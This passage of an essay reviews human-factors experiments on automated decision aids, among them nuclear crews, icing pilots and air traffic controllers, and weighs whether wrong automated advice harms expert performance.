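An artillery officer might know that ammunition counts fall behind during heavy firing, and check the log only then. The officer can't use that knowledge in an experiment where errors are random, so such an experiment could overstate how much wrong advice harms experts' performance. But the knowledge helps only with errors that have a familiar cause.

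### Experts and wrong engagement advice

The nuclear experiment resembles a case in which an artillery battery's guns jam after the officer has ordered it to fire. The interrupted procedure is itself a sign that something needs attention, and the aid has not recommended the wrong battery. Crews handled such a problem equally well whether they had more automation or less, but this does not show that they would reject a wrong recommendation on a normal-looking screen.

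The icing experiment, in which inaccurate commands did commercial pilots the most harm, gives more direct evidence about professionals. But Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 comparison of studies in complex settings used the same categories as the meta-analysis, so it includes only the experiment's tau of 1 for routine performance and omits the result that best supports a trade-off among experts.

Two other studies in that comparison show that a tau of 0 can mean little. The drone-scheduling experiment had only three people in each group. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with 20 air traffic controllers had a tau of 0 on every measure, although the controllers did significantly better with a reliable aid than without one. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do better without it, but the difference was not significant (p = .14).

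Newer work has not settled the dispute. Skraaning and Jamieson report that researchers at Halden are now studying how nuclear crews respond to systemic failures, which resemble wrong advice more than a stuck valve does. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure* (Schreck, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) returned to automated procedures in a simulated nuclear plant and examined workload and trust, which can show whether operators find automation helpful but not whether they catch its mistakes. No newer meta-analysis appears to have replaced the 2014 averages, and no published experiment appears to have given experienced weapons officers a wrong table and a wrong recommendation based on the same false data.
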